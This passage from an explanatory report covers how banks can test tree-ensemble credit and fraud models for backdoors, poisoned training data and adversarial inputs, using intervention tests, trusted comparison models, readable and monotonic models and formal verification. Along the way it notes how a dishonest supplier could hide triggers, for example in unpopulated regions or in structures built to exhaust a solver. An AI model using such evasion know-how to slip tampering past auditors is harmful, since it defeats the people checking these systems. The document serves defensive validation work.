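Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, recommends attack testing more directly. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests that institutions test their controls with simulated attacks, including AI-specific red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. That passage is about criminals who use AI to break into systems, so a bank could follow the advice without trying to fool its own credit model.

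The EU's AI Act is more specific and, unlike the American documents, is law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, so Article 15 would cover the hypothetical loan model. The high-risk category exempts systems that detect financial fraud, such as a model that screens card payments.

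## Tests that do not depend on explanations

A validator can test whether a feature affects a decision without an explanation tool by changing only that feature on a real record, running the model again and comparing the two decisions. SHAP and LIME can produce misleading explanations if the model gives harmless answers to artificial records. That behavior can't distort this test's result for the altered record, because an applicant who submitted the same record would get the same decision. This holds only if the validator's queries go through the same system as customers' applications.

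### Changing one field or two

In the example of the lender whose score is 600 + 40z + 200T, the applicant with z = −1 asks for 12,000 and is refused. The validator keeps income fixed and tries every whole-pound amount from 11,950 to 12,049. Only 12,037 gets the loan approved. Testing can find this amount even though few customers ask for such amounts, because the validator chooses which ones to try. But a test that went up from 11,950 in steps of 50 would miss it, because it would never try an amount ending in 37.

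A higher income should help an applicant, so a changed decision isn't always a flaw. The validator therefore has to decide in advance which changes should have little effect. This lender might expect an extra £100 on a £12,000 loan to move the score by no more than five points. Linked fields also have to change together, so the test must recalculate the instalment whenever it changes the loan amount.

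Triggers with several parts are much harder to find. If a model has d fields and the validator tries v values for each of k fields at once, one record needs

(number of ways to choose k of the d fields) × vᵏ

model runs. With eight fields and 100 values for each, that is 800 runs for single fields, 280,000 for pairs and 56 million for groups of three. Trying all eight together would take 10¹⁶.

Even 100 values may be too few. The backdoor described at the start required a loan of exactly 7,313 with "wedding" as the purpose. If the bank offers loans of up to £50,000, 100 randomly chosen amounts have a 0.2% chance of including 7,313. Trying every amount with each of ten purposes takes 500,000 runs, which is quick on the bank's own computer. On a vendor's server that answers one query a second, it would take nearly six days.

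Attack programs such as those Zeng and colleagues tested can search many fields at once while keeping within the rules that real records follow. But they usually look for changes that improve the score step by step, and if a backdoor needs two exact values, the score may not improve until both are right.

White-box access makes it much easier to test single fields in tree models. A tree's output can change only when a field crosses a threshold in one of the tree's questions, so testing one value in each range the thresholds create covers every possible value. The loan model's 500 trees contain at most 15,500 questions, so about 15,500 runs would test every value of every numerical field, one field at a time, for a given applicant.

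### How many random records are enough

A validator who doesn't know which values to try can generate random records. If a share p of them contain the trigger, the chance of seeing it at least once in n records is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%,

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Frequency of the trigger | Records needed | Time at 100,000 records a second | Time at 10 records a second |
|---|---|---|---|
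| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | under a second | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 hours | 9.5 years |

About one in a billion random records would match a secret code of 30 yes-or-no conditions, like the one described earlier. A bank could test that many records overnight on its own computer. Testing enough records to find a 60-condition code would take the same computer about a million years.

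How often the trigger appears in test records depends on how the validator generates them. Only one real application in 1,000 is for an amount ending in 37, partly because people prefer round numbers, but one in 100 random whole-pound amounts has that ending. A validator using random amounts would therefore find this trigger after about 300 records instead of 3,000.

A validator can also test applications that contain the trigger without noticing it. Among 3,000 typical applicants to this lender, about 68 have incomes high enough for approval, and about three more get approved because of the trigger. Three extra approvals are well within normal variation, so the validator can't recognise them as wrong from the decisions alone. The validator also needs some idea of what each decision should have been.

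### Comparing the model with one trained on trusted data

A bank can look for a hidden trigger by training a second model on data that the suspected supplier or insider could not have touched, running both models on the same records and examining the largest disagreements. If ordinary differences in training move scores by about 10 points, an application with the trigger whose two scores differ by 200 points will be near the top of the list.

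*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025), a study of how to add and remove training data without retraining the model from scratch, reports that boosted trees trained on clean data rarely gave the attacker's chosen answer to records with a trigger. After the researchers added poisoned rows, the trees gave it every time. Removing the influence of those rows brought the rate of these answers back to the clean model's level, though the researchers already knew which rows to remove.

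The comparison model must not learn from the suspect labels. In Dey and Islam's image experiment, the audit did little better than chance when it used the poisoned model. When it used the same type of network trained on clean labels, it ranked a false label as more suspicious than a correct one 99.5% of the time. This was a control rather than a practical defence, because anyone who had all the clean labels wouldn't need the audit.

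A bank needs much less trusted data to detect poisoning that affects a whole group. Suppose the broker's false reports have led the loan model to estimate a 5% default risk for self-employed drivers, when the true figure is 15%. A trusted set of 20,000 loans might include 200 of these drivers, of whom about 30 would have defaulted. The model would predict 10. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, so the bank would have good reason to examine the broker's records.

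Some banks kept their older scoring tools when they introduced machine learning, and these could serve as comparison models. However, an old scorecard will disagree with a new model for many reasons unrelated to tampering, including the new model's better accuracy. The comparison also fails if both training sets contain the same poisoned data, or if none of the test records contains the trigger. Validators can make a missing trigger less likely by running both models on the altered and random records from the earlier tests.

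### Models that people can read

A lender can also use a model that a validator can read directly. A scorecard gives points for each answer, such as 20 for three years in a job, and adds them up. An additive model works similarly but can use a curve for each field:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

The validator can plot every curve in an additive model. A bonus for one exact loan amount would appear as a narrow spike, provided the plot is detailed enough to show it. A purely additive model can't contain a bonus that applies only to wedding loans of exactly 7,313, because the loan's purpose has the same effect at every amount. Some additive models include terms for pairs of fields, which would allow such a bonus, but the validator could inspect each pair's table.

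The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 credit classifiers in which ensembles consistently gained 3–5 points of ROC AUC on a 0–100 scale, a substantial advantage for a lender.

Newer additive models have a much smaller performance disadvantage. One of them, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), uses boosted trees to learn the curves. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models on 24 real-world datasets, not all of them financial. LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program, had an average ROC AUC of 0.909, while EBM and XGBoost both had 0.908.

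*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports a ROC AUC on card fraud of 0.981 for both EBM and XGBoost, and 0.979 for logistic regression. However, ROC AUC can hide important differences when fraud is this rare. The dataset's anonymised fields also make a readable model much less useful, because a validator can read the curve for a field without knowing what the field means.

### What monotonic constraints cost

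A monotonic constraint lets the estimated risk move in only one direction as a field increases. For example, more missed payments can never make an applicant look safer. The main boosted-tree programs can enforce such constraints during training, so a lender can keep its 500-tree model and still guarantee this behaviour.

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets, using three programs. The figures below are percentage reductions from the unconstrained model's score, so a negative figure means the constrained model did better.

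| Dataset | Training records | Constrained fields | Average ROC AUC cost | PR-AUC cost across programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | −0.1% to 0.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | −0.1% to 0.6% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.3% to 1.5% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 13.6% to 16.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 2.5% |

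Constraints reduced performance almost not at all on the two largest datasets, which most resemble a big lender's loan book. On the Polish data, a modest loss of ROC AUC came with a large loss of PR-AUC, which is a reason for caution with models of rare events. With only five datasets, it is hard to tell how much of that loss came from the small sample and how much from constraining so many fields.

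### Whether readable models resist attack

Monotonic constraints can prevent some backdoors. If a larger loan can never lower the predicted risk, a model can't refuse 12,036 and approve 12,037 for the same applicant. The same constraint also makes the wedding backdoor easier to find. If the model approves a wedding loan of 7,313, it must also approve every smaller wedding loan for an otherwise identical applicant. With random purposes and whole-pound amounts up to £50,000, the share of records the backdoor affects rises from one in 500,000 to about one in 70. The validator would need about 200 random records instead of 1.5 million.

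The protection is incomplete. Koklev constrained only 20–64% of the fields, and categories such as loan purpose have no natural order to constrain. A backdoor could use an unconstrained field, or an extreme value in the permitted direction of a constrained one, such as a very high income.

Applicants can also still evade a monotonic model by overstating their income to get a better score. The lender at least knows from the constraint which way people have an incentive to lie about each constrained field. Being able to read a model doesn't make it resistant either. The one-step attack on card-fraud detection described earlier worked against a logistic regression, one of the simplest readable models.

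Poisoned data can produce readable but false rules. If the broker's reports make self-employed drivers look like safe borrowers, a scorecard will give them extra points. A validator can see those points, but has to know enough about drivers to question them. Direct comparisons of readable and opaque credit models under poisoning are hard to find, so the main argument for readable models is that they make flaws visible.

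### Proving what a tree model cannot do

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every possible record, including those nobody has submitted. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a general version of the intervention test. The program checks whether any two records that differ only in a chosen set of fields receive opposite decisions by a chosen margin.

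The program represents each answer in each tree as 0 or 1 and requires every tree to reach exactly one end point. It writes these equations once for each of the two records and requires the unchanged fields to match. A standard optimisation solver then either finds such a pair or proves that none exists.

Varshney and colleagues ran 1,290 queries about single fields on models of 4 to 800 trees, including German Credit models with 500 and 800. Every query finished within the one-hour limit on a single processor core, while two earlier methods ran out of time on 205 and 153 queries. Allowing up to five fields to change at once didn't slow the program. The hypothetical loan model has 500 trees, which is within the range researchers can check today.

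The program will almost certainly find a pair for a field like income, which should affect the decision. The test is more useful for fields that shouldn't affect the decision, or with an added limit on how much a field may change. The lender would also have to replace the study's 50% boundary between decisions with its own 8% limit.

The search can produce unrealistic pairs. On census data, the basic version found a person listed as never having worked but also as having a transport job and working 92 hours a week. Varshney and colleagues added two ways to keep the search near real data, which reduced the average distance from the nearest real record from 0.57 to 0.17. In one of the improved examples, someone with a doctorate still had about the same education score as a person with a bachelor's degree.

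Keeping the search near past data could be a security mistake. One of the two methods excludes regions with no past records, which is where a careful attacker would put a trigger. A validator looking for backdoors should exclude only records that break the application system's rules and keep the rest, however unusual.

### Sudden jumps and how common they are

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, search for a pattern that closely matches an exact-value trigger. In a glitch, the output jumps one way and then back again as a single field rises slightly. For three increasing values x⁻, x and x⁺ of that field, its size is

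min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ − x⁻).

In the loan-score example, the amounts £12,036, £12,037 and £12,038 give 200 points over £2, or 100 points per pound. A jump of 3 points within a range of £500 would give only 0.006 points per pound.

Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined, though they had no reason to suspect tampering in any of them. A 200-tree bankruptcy model had glitches in all 16 fields. In a breast cancer model, the estimated chance of malignancy went from 80% to 29% and back to 71% as one measurement rose slightly, and three oncologists confirmed that this made no sense. A glitch is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, though a very large one deserves investigation. The program handled models of up to 1,000 trees, but some searches ran out of time.

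### Counting sensitive regions and bounding one applicant's risk

A lender may also want to know how much of the input space has a problem. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides the space into regions at the trees' thresholds and estimates how many regions contain records whose output would change substantially if a chosen field changed. This is much harder than finding one such record. With models of 10 to 100 trees, the program finished 1,552 of 3,194 tasks within 30 minutes each. It finished fewer than half of the tasks with more than 400 thresholds, and the loan model could have thousands.

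Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive in at most 1% of the input space. The limit might help with fairness, but it would do little against backdoors, because a model whose trigger occupies a billionth of the space would easily pass.

Bounds for one applicant are much easier to calculate. Let mᵢ be the lowest output that tree i can give to any version of the application that the applicant could submit. Then

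F(x′) ≥ b + η·m₁ + η·m₂ + … + η·m_M

for every permitted version x′. An 8% risk corresponds to F ≈ −2.44. If the right-hand side is at or above that number, no permitted change can get the applicant approved.

The bound can overestimate how much the trees lower F. If one tree lowers F for loans under £5,000 and another for loans over £8,000, the bound counts both reductions, although no loan can receive both. When the bound is inconclusive, the validator can use an exact solver.

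Fast certificates already exist for the opposite purpose, helping refused applicants. *CERBO* (2026) certifies that a person has recourse, meaning an achievable change that would get them a favourable decision. Certification took a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person for XGBoost and LightGBM models of up to 1,000 trees. Proving security takes more work because the proof has to rule out every permitted change, whereas one successful change is enough to prove recourse.

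These running times come from models that nobody designed to resist verification. Varshney and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard even when each tree has only one split, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof uses a model in which one field matters only if some of the other fields' contributions add up exactly to a target number. A dishonest supplier could try to hide a trigger in a similar way so that the solver runs out of time. A timeout should therefore count as a failure to establish safety.

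### Which tests find which flaws

The table leaves out unauthorised edits to an approved model file because the hash check described earlier catches those with less effort. It also leaves out verified training and noise at prediction time because they are defences, not tests of a finished model.

| Test | What it can find | Access needed | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one or two fields on real records | Simple triggers and fields that matter when they shouldn't | Black-box, with enough queries | Untried values and triggers with more parts |
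| Search for altered records that obey the rules | Combinations of small changes that flip a decision | Black-box with scores, or white-box | Attacks that the search missed |
| Run n random records | Faults that affect many records, if the validator can recognise a wrong answer | Black-box | Triggers rarer than about 3/n |
| Compare with a model trained on trusted data | Poisoned groups, and triggers present in the test records | Black-box, plus trusted data | Poison in both training sets, and triggers absent from the test records |
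| Use a readable or monotonic model | Strange rules and curves; constraints also prevent some triggers | White-box | False applications, plausible but poisoned rules, and triggers in unconstrained fields |
| Verify a tree model formally | Any violation of the stated property, or a proof that there is none | White-box | Flaws outside that property or in the surrounding software, and anything left undecided by a timeout |
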